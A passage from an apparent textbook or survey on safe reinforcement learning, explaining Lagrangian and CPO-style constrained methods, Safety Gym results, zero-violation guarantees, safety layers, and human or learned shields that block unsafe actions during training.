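
L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier, λ (lambda), cannot be negative. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises L when λ is set, for each policy, to make L as small as possible. If a policy breaks the limit, increasing λ lowers L without bound, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy keeps within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return among those that keep within the limit.

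In practice, training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its return and cost.
2. Adjust the policy to raise its return minus λ times its excess cost.
3. Set λ to max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)), where α is a learning rate.

The multiplier rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Bista calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

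In the two-route example, raising q changes L at a rate of 0.154 − 0.1λ. The agent does best by always taking the short route when λ is below 1.54 and the long route when λ is above it. At 1.54, all mixtures of the two routes score the same, and the one with q = 0.5 just meets the limit. The multiplier is therefore a danger penalty whose size is set by training. Its value of 1.54 is consistent with the threshold of 1.71 from the previous section, because that penalty arrived on the second step and discounting reduced it to 1.71 × 0.9 = 1.54.

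Finding the penalty takes time, and the agent falls in the meantime. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent chooses the better route after every batch of 100 episodes. At first it always takes the short route, which exceeds the limit by 0.05 falls per episode, so λ rises by 0.025 per batch. After 62 batches, λ passes 1.54, and the agent has fallen about 620 times, twice as often as the limit allows. From then on, the agent alternates between the long and short routes from one batch to the next. Its average cost is now at the limit, but every other batch still exceeds it.

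*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) shows the same sequence in a larger task. Early in training, the controller followed the demand for power closely but broke its temperature constraints. As the multipliers grew, it learned to stay within the constraints and follow demand only where they allowed it. It ended with fewer and smaller violations than controllers trained with fixed penalties.

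A constraint can also keep a badly chosen progress reward from making the trained agent more dangerous, though training itself may still become more dangerous. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for setting off on the short route. A fixed penalty of 1.72 for falling, which was enough before, no longer outweighs the short route's advantage, so a fully trained agent falls in one episode out of ten. With a limit of 0.05, the multiplier climbs to 3.54 and the average number of falls still settles at the limit. But the climb takes 142 batches instead of 62, and the agent falls about 800 more times on the way. A potential-based reward would not affect the multiplier, since it shifts the value of both routes equally.

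### Overshoot and oscillation

Most policies change gradually instead of switching at once, which makes them overshoot. If q starts above 0.5 in the two-route example, λ keeps rising until q has come down to 0.5. λ is then at its highest, so q continues to fall. The agent becomes more cautious than necessary, λ drops, and q rises past 0.5 again. If both quantities change in small steps proportional to their gradients, they keep oscillating around the solution and the swings don't shrink.

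*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the Lagrange multiplier as a controller. The ordinary multiplier adds up past excess costs, which makes it an integral controller, a type prone to overshoot. The paper adds a proportional term, which depends on the current excess, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the cost is rising. The proportional term shrinks as soon as the cost comes down, which damps oscillations. The derivative term can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit. With these changes, the method achieved the best results on the Safety Gym benchmark at the time.

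*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the combined effect of all unknown influences on the cost and compensates for it. The ordinary and three-term multipliers are special cases of this method. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that L is linear in λ when the policy is fixed, so minimising it exactly always puts λ at one end of its allowed range. The penalty then jumps between zero and its maximum, a "bang-bang" response. They change the objective so that intermediate values of λ can be best. In several settings of the HASARD benchmark, their agents earned more reward than a human baseline at a lower average cost.

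A single multiplier also gives the safety constraint the same weight in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. This makes oscillation worse at first, partly because the network generalises from hazards to nearby safe areas and penalises those too. The method adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian that responds to violations immediately, before the multiplier has adjusted.

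### Constrained policy optimisation

The Lagrangian method is designed to satisfy the limit by the end of training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep every policy during training within the limit, at least approximately. CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update, so it does not have to wait for the previous value to rise.

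CPO belongs to a family of methods that keep each new policy inside a trust region, meaning that its action probabilities may differ only slightly from those of the old policy. Data collected with the old policy then still give a fair idea of what the new one will earn and cost. If Δ is the change to the network's weights, CPO chooses the Δ that solves

maximise g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

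Here g and b are the gradients of the return and the cost, which give the direction in which each grows fastest. The number c is the current cost minus the limit. The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the action probabilities, and δ sets the size of the trust region. If no step inside the region can satisfy the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the cost most. It then checks the proposed step against its cost estimates and shortens it if necessary.

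CPO has to estimate the cost from a sample of episodes, so it can exceed the limit in the two-route example. If it knew the exact cost, it would raise q from 0.3 to 0.5 in one step, if the trust region permitted, using up the remaining allowance of 0.02 falls, and stop there. In a batch of 100 episodes at q = 0.5, the agent falls five times on average, but about a quarter of such batches contain three falls or fewer. After a batch with three falls, CPO estimates the cost at 0.03 and may raise q to 0.7, where the agent falls in 7% of episodes.

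Other errors come from the method itself. CPO treats the return and the cost as straight lines near the current weights, and it assumes that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. Achiam and colleagues proved that, even if CPO solved its trust-region problem exactly, the new policy's cost could exceed the limit by as much as

√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. With the common settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 1,400ε. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound says nothing once ε is above about 0.07. There is a version of the update with a full guarantee, but its steps are very small when γ is close to 1.

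To allow for these errors, Achiam and colleagues made the constraint stricter. During training, they learned a model that predicted the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, and they added this probability to each state's cost. This resembles intrinsic fear, except that the prediction is added to the cost instead of changing the reward.

The experiments with constrained policy optimization (CPO) used simulated robots in two tasks. In one, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the safety cost close to the limit in all environments, while a Lagrangian method often ended up above or below it. In the circle task with a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian agent roughly met the limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. Its cost then rose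 faster than the penalty multiplier. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept agents within the limit in the simplest environments, but it could reduce their return substantially.

Fixed penalties did worse than constraints. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the four-legged robot earned high rewards but incurred a very high cost, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. These results supported using constraints, but most of the comparisons measured the stricter cost that CPO was trained on rather than the original cost.

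### The Safety Gym experiments

In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested these methods on a common set of tasks called Safety Gym. It has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and moves in a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The three tasks for each robot are reaching a goal, pressing the right button, and pushing a box to a goal. Each combination of robot and task has two difficulty levels with hazards, for a total of 18 environments. Each also has a version without hazards for testing task performance alone.

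The obstacles include circles on the ground that the robot should not enter, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. Their layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe path. The cost is 1 for every step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. The reward is dense and includes a bonus for moving towards the goal, so all the agents in these experiments learned from shaped rewards.

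Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. The unconstrained algorithms were PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which both restrict how far a policy can change in one update. The constrained algorithms were CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO.

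The table gives averages over all 18 environments as percentages of PPO's results. Violation is how far the final policy's average cost exceeds the limit, and cost rate is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps.

| Algorithm | Cost rate | Violation | Return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 100.4% | 113.2% | 109.4% |
| CPO | 64.6% | 59.3% | 78.4% |
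| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.5% | 2.6% | 24% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 26.5% | 1.8% | 33.1% |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 98% of the excess cost but kept only a quarter to a third of the return. CPO kept more of the return because it mostly failed to enforce the limit. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, so CPO's higher return does not count in its favour.

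The averages conceal large differences between robots. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return with Point but only 5% with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing with Doggo. The unconstrained algorithms taught Doggo to walk, and the Lagrangian ones met the cost limit with simpler robots, but no method taught Doggo to walk while meeting the limit. An agent that barely moves can have a low cost without learning to avoid anything. CPO's excess cost with Doggo was even higher than PPO's.

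CPO's poor performance contradicted the 2017 results, although Achiam was an author of both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute it to approximation errors in environments harder than the earlier ones. Another possible reason is that they left out the learned prediction of danger, which had almost completely made up for CPO's errors in the original experiments. The comparison therefore shows that plain CPO is unreliable, but not how well the full method would have done. Ray and colleagues also tuned the settings by hand and warn that the results do not show the best each type of algorithm can achieve.

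They expected better results from agents that learn a model of their environment or remember past experience, because an agent with neither must keep having accidents to keep learning about them. More recent figures are consistent with this. *RECREG* (2026) compares an augmented Lagrangian method with DreamerV3, an unconstrained agent that learns from imagined episodes. On the easier of two tasks in which Point has to reach a goal, the constrained agent earned 86% of DreamerV3's return with a fifth of its violation rate. On the harder task, where hazards are dense, it earned 62% of the return with slightly less than a fifth of the violation rate.

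Researchers still use these tasks in an updated version called Safety Gymnasium. Newer benchmarks cover other kinds of limits. *CRAX* (2026), for example, includes speed limits, height limits and restrictions on which limbs may touch the ground. Designers can make its tasks harder or easier by changing the allowed cost.

### The case for separating task and safety

Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements should be separate from the task reward and that constraints are a natural way to express them, though they do not argue for any particular algorithm. They point out that engineers already treat safety as keeping a system away from hazardous conditions, not as a quantity to trade against performance.

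They argue that a designer cannot convert a safety requirement into the right penalty, or check a proposed penalty, without first training an agent. In the two-route example, a designer who wants at most 0.05 falls per episode can state that limit without knowing how dangerous the short route is. A fixed penalty cannot reliably produce this result even if the designer knows every probability, since a penalty of 1.70 gives 0.1 falls per episode and a penalty of 1.72 gives none.

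They also argue that a safety requirement usually has a point beyond which more safety is not useful in practice. A limit expresses this directly, whereas a penalty continues to reward every further reduction in cost. The argument is plausible for wear on a joint or exposure to heat, but less so for injuries, where most people would still prefer 0.01 to 0.05 per episode if nothing else got worse. A constrained agent has no incentive to make that improvement once it meets the limit.

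Finally, a fixed penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not necessarily keep the agent safe during training. Ray and colleagues present constraints as the answer, because one can require every policy during training to meet the limit. However, the Lagrangian methods in their experiments do not enforce this requirement early in training. An agent with a multiplier of 0 has even less incentive to avoid danger than one with a fixed penalty.

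Critics object that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, for example, hitting a vase has no cost, so a constrained agent could break it in every episode and still be counted as perfectly safe.

Ray and colleagues accept that cost functions need to be specified, but reply that the techniques that infer a reward function from human judgements can also infer a cost function. They expect separating the reward from the cost to make this easier, because a list of things to do and a list of things not to do are each simpler than a mixture of both. They also expect prohibitions to carry over between tasks. A cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling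 another.

These are conjectures, and the Safety Gym experiments did not test them, since all the cost functions were written by hand. The point about reuse seems the strongest. If a designer changes the task reward, a fixed penalty may become too small or too large, while a limit on collisions keeps its meaning. The objection still applies to harms nobody thought to include, because those have a cost of zero under either approach.

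### When no violation is acceptable

A limit on average cost can permit very bad episodes. An agent with no cost in 39 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the fortieth averages 25 per episode, which meets Safety Gym's limit. *Physical AI* notes that neither Lagrangian methods nor CPO guarantee safety in any single episode. Some newer methods therefore focus on the worst episodes instead of the average. *SteinGate* (2026) presents one such method and compares it with an earlier one that models rare, very high costs.

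Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the cost limit to zero. They argue that a positive limit makes sense for battery use or wear but not for collisions with people. However, existing methods work badly with a limit of zero. Because the average cost can never be below this limit, a Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. If it starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely for a long time, and if it becomes too high, the agent stays overcautious permanently.

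CPO has a different problem, which Wagner and colleagues show with a small example. An agent can choose to enter a state in which one action safely earns a reward and another risks a cost. An untrained agent sometimes picks the risky action. This breaks the cost limit, so CPO switches to reducing cost as fast as possible. The fastest reduction includes entering the state less often, so the agent never becomes more likely to enter it, even though it could have learned to act safely there.

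At each update, SB-TRPO estimates the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and requires only a fraction β of it, usually 75%. If the current cost is 20 and the lowest reachable cost is 12, the new policy's cost may be at most 14. This leaves the algorithm some room to raise the reward. In practice, it calculates one step that would raise the reward most and another that would reduce the cost most, and mixes the two.

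Wagner and colleagues proved that an idealised version converges to the lowest achievable cost and, if β is below 1, to the highest return possible at that cost. The proof requires a finite number of states and an exact solution at every update. For the practical version, they proved only that a small enough step reduces the cost, and that it does not lower the return if reducing cost and raising return do not conflict too strongly. These results also assume exact gradients, which are not available in practice.

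SB-TRPO was compared with ten other algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and a violation limit of zero. In the task where Car drives in a circle, 99% of SB-TRPO's episodes had no violation. In the harder goal task with Point, 68% had none. CPO reached 86% there, but its average return was negative. PPO-Lagrangian's average return was slightly higher than SB-TRPO's, but only 47% of its episodes had no violation.

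SB-TRPO therefore offers a better compromise than the alternatives, but an agent that violates its constraint in a third of episodes is far from meeting a ban on violations. Its average cost in that task was 18, which would have satisfied the old limit of 25. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy estimates limit all these methods, and they recommend additional safeguards in deployment. They do not address safe exploration, because they assume that training takes place in a simulator or another setting where accidents do no harm.

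### Underestimated costs

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) attributes many violations during training to systematic underestimation of costs. Whenever an agent exceeds its cost limit, training moves it towards actions with low estimated costs, but some of those estimates are low only by chance. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The lower of the two estimates is 0.05 three times out of four, so an agent that picks the action with the lower estimate expects an average cost of 0.075 instead of 0.1. Training then uses this estimate to update those for earlier states, which spreads the error.

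Gao and colleagues ran the same policy for 1,000 episodes and compared its real costs with the agent's estimates. Both CPO and the three-term Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues consistently underestimated costs.

MICE corrects the cost estimates using a memory of states in which the agent recently incurred a cost. When the agent reaches a new state, MICE compares it with the ten most similar states in the memory and adds a cost that grows with the similarity. It raises this added cost's weight when the estimates are too low and reduces it when they are too high. The weight also shrinks over time so that the estimates can settle at the true values.

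Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six seeds and a cost limit of 25. MICE exceeded the cost limit much less often than the other methods and earned similar returns. In the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. A general increase in caution does not seem to explain this, because replacing the memory with a constant extra cost lowered returns, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

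The theory behind MICE is weaker than these results. Its bound on the worst violation is CPO's bound minus the expected total of the extra cost, which is what running CPO with a stricter limit would give. The proof that the cost estimates converge assumes a finite task in which the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Such an agent would repeat every dangerous action infinitely often, which safe exploration is meant to prevent. The memory also starts empty, so the agent has to incur some costs before the correction begins to work. For uses such as driving, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory with existing data.

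### Guarantees of zero violation

Some algorithms are proven to keep the agent within its limits throughout training, provided it already knows one safe way to behave. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) assume that the agent starts with a policy whose costs are known and strictly below the limits. For a self-driving car, this could be a controller that follows fixed rules and drives slowly. Their algorithm handles several rewards at once, but its safety mechanism works the same way with one.

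Before each episode, the algorithm calculates the highest cost that the newly learned policy could have, given the data so far. It then chooses at random between the new policy and the known safe one, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit even in this worst case. If the highest possible cost is C, the limit is d and the safe policy's cost is c₀, it uses the safe policy with probability

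(C − d) / (C − c₀)

whenever C is above d. In the two-route example, the long route is the known safe policy, with a cost of 0. At the start, the agent has no information about the short route, so C is 1 and it takes the long route with probability 0.95. Even if the short route always led to a fall, the expected number of falls would be only 0.05. As the agent gathers data, C drops towards the true value of 0.1, and the probability of taking the long route drops to 0.5. The agent thus approaches the best permitted policy without ever exceeding the limit.

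Staying safe slows learning, because at first the agent tries the short route only about five times in 100 episodes. Li and colleagues proved that the gap between the learned policy and the best safe one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T episodes. The bound grows with the inverse square of the safe policy's margin below the limit, so a margin five times smaller makes it 25 times larger. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses this weakness with a method that first learns a safe policy with a larger margin, while keeping every episode within the limits.

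"Zero violation" here means only that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit throughout training, so the two-route agent still falls occasionally.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the agent knowing a safe policy. Li and colleagues show that if the agent knows such a policy but not its costs, it can estimate them without violations by running the policy first. If it has no safe policy, it has to find one by trial and error. The total violation is then no longer zero, but it stays below a constant however long training lasts.

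Other theoretical results accept some violation and limit its total. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) starts with a stricter safety constraint and gradually relaxes it. The total violation, counted so that safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones, then hardly grows with the length of training, but the guaranteed rate of learning is very slow. The proof bounds the agent's average loss of return per episode in proportion to T^(−1/6), where T is the number of episodes. Reducing that bound tenfold therefore takes a million times as many episodes, compared with a hundred times as many for a bound proportional to 1/√T.

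*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies the limit to each step, so an agent cannot make up for a dangerous step with a cautious one later. It assumes only that a safe policy exists, and the agent does not need to know that policy. The total violation may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode approaches zero.

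Li and colleagues' proofs apply to tasks with a finite number of states and actions, in which the algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. With camera images, states rarely repeat, so these counts would stay near zero and the worst-case cost near its maximum. The algorithm would rarely depart from its initial safe policy.

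## Blocking or correcting unsafe actions during training

Li and colleagues can keep every training policy within its cost limit because their agent starts with a safe policy to fall back on. Any agent that must avoid accidents from its first step needs outside knowledge of this kind, which can come from a model of the environment, logged data, a safe starting policy or a person who watches the agent. A shield is a component outside the learned policy that uses such knowledge to block or correct an action before it reaches the environment.

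### What an agent cannot learn safely

Suppose the two routes look alike, and the hazard is on the left in one version of the task and on the right in another. Before its first trip, the agent has no data that distinguish the versions, so whichever route it tries first is the dangerous one in one of them. No learning algorithm can change this. The agent must either stay at the fork or find out where the hazard is from another source.

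*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) makes the same point about agents that learn without a model of their environment. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) adds that an agent needs more than one accident to learn, because the negative reward has to spread back to earlier decisions.

An agent also needs more than a safe place to start. Yang and colleagues prove that an agent confined to a safe zone can enlarge it only if data from inside the zone reduce the agent's uncertainty about what lies outside. This requires an assumption of continuity, such as that similar actions in similar states have similar results.

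### The safety layer

Dalal and colleagues consider physical systems, such as data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below their limits at all times. A valve or a motor has infinitely many settings, so a classifier trained on old data can't rule out the dangerous ones one by one, as it could if there were only a few possible actions. Dalal and colleagues therefore add a safety layer, which changes each proposed action by the smallest amount that keeps the next state within the limits.

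The layer needs to predict how an action will affect the quantity in question, which they call a safety signal. If c is the signal now and c′ is the signal one step later, the model is

c′ ≈ c + g(s)·a

where a is the vector of action components. A small neural network takes the state and outputs g(s), the sensitivity of the signal to each component. The prediction is linear in the action, but the sensitivities can depend on the state in complicated ways. Training minimises the squared prediction error on logged transitions. The developers do not need to know which policy produced the log, which helps where people or complicated software have been running the plant.

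If the policy proposes an action u and the limit is C, the layer finds the action a that solves

minimise ½‖a − u‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C

If u already satisfies the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the smallest correction ends exactly on the limit. The Lagrangian is ½‖a − u‖² + λ(c + g·a − C), and setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = u − λg. Substituting this into c + g·a = C gives the multiplier:

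λ = (c + g·u − C) / (g·g)

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. If it is negative, λ is 0.

For example, a machine has a temperature of 0.8, a limit of 0.9 and two controls. One unit of the first control raises the temperature by 0.3, and one unit of the second raises it by 0.1. The policy proposes 0.5 for both, which would bring the temperature to 1.0. The excess is 0.1 and g·g is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1, so λ is 0.1/0.1 = 1. The layer corrects each control in proportion to its effect, subtracting 0.3 from the first and 0.1 from the second. This leaves 0.2 and 0.4, for a predicted temperature of 0.9.

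When there are several limits, the layer calculates λ for each one and applies only the largest correction. This is exact if no more than one limit matters at a time, as when a robot is close to a single wall. Dalal and colleagues saw no problems near corners. The calculation takes three lines of code, whereas an earlier method by Pham and colleagues ran an iterative solver at every step and needed constraints written by hand.

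The layer checks only one step ahead, so it works only where a late correction can still prevent harm. In the two-route example, the first step along the short route violates nothing, so the layer would allow it. If the agent cannot turn back at the halfway point, the layer then has no safe action to substitute. Dalal and colleagues argue that the physical systems they have in mind respond quickly enough if the layer starts correcting somewhat before the real limit.

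### Safety layer or penalty

Dalal and colleagues compared the layer with danger penalties in four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set the velocity of a ball, in one dimension or three, to follow a target that jumped every two seconds. The ball had to stay between 0 and 1 in every dimension. In the other two, the agent steered a spaceship to a fixed target by firing its engines, either in a corridor between two walls or in a diamond-shaped arena. The agent received a reward of 1,000 only when the spaceship reached the target. In all four tasks, a violation ended the episode.

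The penalised agents received −1 in the ball tasks and −1,000 in the spaceship tasks whenever they came within a certain margin of the boundary. Dalal and colleagues tried six margins from 0.08 to 0.23 in each task, with ten random seeds per margin. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation. In every task, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every margin. The best margin differed from task to task without any clear pattern.

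They then compared three agents that used the same learning algorithm: one with no safeguard, one with the penalty at the best margin for each task, and one with the safety layer. In the ball tasks, the agent with the penalty did better than the unprotected agent, but the agent with the layer learned much faster and earned the highest return. In the spaceship tasks, the unprotected agent never found a reasonable policy, and the penalty made matters worse, driving returns far below zero. Only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target. It had no violations in any of the four tasks with any of the ten seeds.

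The layer made learning faster because violations ended episodes. An untrained spaceship that keeps hitting walls seldom reaches the target, so it has little to learn from. When the layer keeps it off the walls, it drifts until it finds the target by chance. The same speed-up is less likely in a task where the most rewarding behaviour lies close to the safety limit.

The count of zero violations comes from the evaluation episodes. It excludes any violations in the training episodes between them, and any in the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that supplied data for the layer's model. Those random episodes ended at a time limit or at a violation, and they probably included many violations. Dalal and colleagues compare this procedure to a real plant, where a cautious backup controller takes over when the system crosses a conservative limit. The comparison is fair for a data centre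 that has such a controller, but not for a vehicle that learns where the walls are by hitting them, because it would crash while collecting the data.

The penalised agents started without prior data about danger, and Dalal and colleagues tried only one penalty size in each task. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for using such data, but weaker evidence against penalties in general.

Logs from normal operation may not be good enough, however. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. The layer's performance depended on how wide a range of situations the data covered. A careful operator's logs contain little about what happens near the limits, where the layer needs to be right.

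### Leaving safe movements alone

A shield can slow learning by restricting more than it has to. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found this fault in ATACOM, a safety layer for robots. ATACOM lets a robot move freely along the boundary of the safe region but, when the robot is near the boundary, slows movement toward or away from it. A robot arm just above a table can hardly move down, as intended, but it also has trouble moving up.

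The new version calculates how fast each constraint value would rise under the proposed action and ignores every constraint whose value would fall, so the arm can move away from the table at full speed. The method needs equations for the constraints and a model of how the robot moves. If both are perfect, the original method's safety guarantee still holds, because the new version relaxes limits only on actions that lead away from danger.

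Magliano and colleagues tested this in simulation with 15 seeds per experiment. In two tasks, a robot arm had to hit an air hockey puck into a goal. In the third, a drone had to follow a moving target around an obstacle. Agents with directional constraints learned faster than those with the original layer and generally committed no more violations, except early in training, when they had more freedom to move. Their violations stayed close to zero.

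An ordinary learning algorithm without constraints performed better in the drone task and in one version of the air hockey task, but its final policies violated the constraints. In those tasks the policy that maximizes reward is unsafe, so any effective shield must reduce performance somewhat.

### A person who can intervene

People can easily recognise some dangers that are hard to put into equations. Saunders and colleagues therefore have a person check each action the agent proposes and replace it with a safe one if it would be catastrophic. The agent also receives a penalty for proposing a catastrophic action. Because nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps, a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions and then takes over permanently. Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker's threshold low enough to catch nearly all catastrophes, so it also blocks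 some harmless actions.

"Trial without Error" tested this in three Atari games, with one kind of catastrophe chosen for each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment and so did not need to be good at the game. A person watched for about four and a half hours, and the Blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

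Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but some deaths still occurred.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty after the human phase but had no Blocker. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. Agents trained with only the penalty caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but their catastrophe rate did not seem to be approaching zero in any game.

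The difficulty is the amount of human time, which Saunders and colleagues calculate as

time per decision × steps per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, each decision took 0.8 seconds, the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 steps, and the Blocker needed 120 examples, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, it attempted a catastrophe only about once every 100,000 steps, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. A person therefore has to watch a safer agent for longer before the Blocker has enough examples.

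Dangers that an agent reaches only after long training also take a lot of human time to guard against. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them. Saunders and colleagues suggest agents that seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them, and systems that call a person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar states.

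### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

A person can also judge dangerous behaviour that is only simulated. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST, which first trains a model of how the environment responds to actions, using random behaviour or safe demonstrations. The model generates imaginary sequences of behaviour, and a user gives a reward to each step. A neural network learns to predict these rewards. An agent acts in the real environment only when the user is satisfied with the predictions, and it uses the model to plan ahead.

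ReQueST generates four kinds of sequence. The first maximises disagreement among several reward predictors, to make the user's answers as informative as possible. The second maximises predicted reward, which exposes behaviour to which the predictor wrongly assigns a high reward. The third minimises predicted reward and so tends to show unsafe states. The fourth maximises novelty.

In a simple navigation task, training episodes started in one corner and test episodes in the opposite corner, close to a trap. Agents that gathered data by acting found the goal early, never learned about the trap, and crashed in roughly 70–90% of test episodes. ReQueST's questions covered states in and around the trap, and with enough questions its agent stopped crashing, although it reached the goal in only about 60–80% of episodes. In a car racing game with image input, its agent also stayed on the road better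 than the alternatives.

Both experiments used simulated users and environments with fairly simple dynamics. Part of the safety problem also remains in training the model. Collecting data through random behaviour may take the agent into unsafe states, while a model trained on safe demonstrations has to predict what happens in states that no demonstration reached.

### Comparing an action with a backup policy

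A shield may have a safe policy available without having a formula or a person to judge each action. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use such a backup policy as the standard of comparison. Let R(s, a) be the estimated risk of an eventual accident if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy acts from then on. Let R(s, μ) be the risk if the backup policy μ acts immediately. The shield intervenes when

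R(s, a) − R(s, μ) > η

where η is a small threshold. This difference is called an advantage, although here a large one is bad.

In the two-route example, the backup policy takes the long route and has a risk of 0. The short route has a risk of 0.1, so the difference exceeds a threshold of 0.05 and the shield blocks it. If the agent is already halfway along the short route and cannot turn back, every action has a risk of 0.1, including the backup's, so the difference is 0 and the shield does nothing. A rule that blocked every action with a risk above 0.05 would take control there without making the agent safer.

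After an intervention, the backup policy steers the real robot to safety, but the learning algorithm treats the episode as if it had ended at the moment of intervention with a reward of −1. The agent therefore learns to avoid proposing actions that the shield would block, and any standard learning algorithm can train it.

Wagener and colleagues prove that the policy is then nearly as safe without the shield as the backup policy is. The extra risk is at most

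(η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε

where σ allows for risk estimates that are too low, and ε is the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best one in the modified task. The backup policy only has to be safe from the starting state, not from everywhere. But with γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.01 alone brings the bound to 1, which any probability satisfies. The guarantee is useful only with much smaller thresholds and accurate estimates.

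The shield also reduces performance if the best policy would often trigger it. This loss is at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε, where P is the discounted probability that the best policy triggers an intervention. If P is 10% and γ is 0.99, the first term is 20, and the highest possible return is 100.

Wagener and colleagues tested their method on a simulated point robot, which earned reward for following a circle but had to stay inside a narrower region, and a simulated two-legged runner, which had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. They compared the method with CPO and two algorithms based on Lagrange multipliers. With the runner, the shielded agents had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training, and their final returns were comparable to CPO's.

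### Safe policy priors

Wendl and colleagues also start from a cautious policy, which they call a prior, but their algorithm, SOOPER, tracks the cost incurred so far in each episode. It adds this to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the prior policy. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over. For example, with a limit of 1 and a cost of 0.6 so far, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 0.3 but not one with 0.5.

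The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a cost wherever the agent's model of the environment is uncertain. As data come in, the uncertainty shrinks and the agent can go further before the prior policy takes over. The agent trains on imagined episodes in this model, which end whenever the prior would step in. It then receives a cautious estimate of what the prior would earn from there, instead of a fixed penalty like the −1 that Wagener and colleagues use. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover only where it can do better than the prior. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect the data that let it go further.

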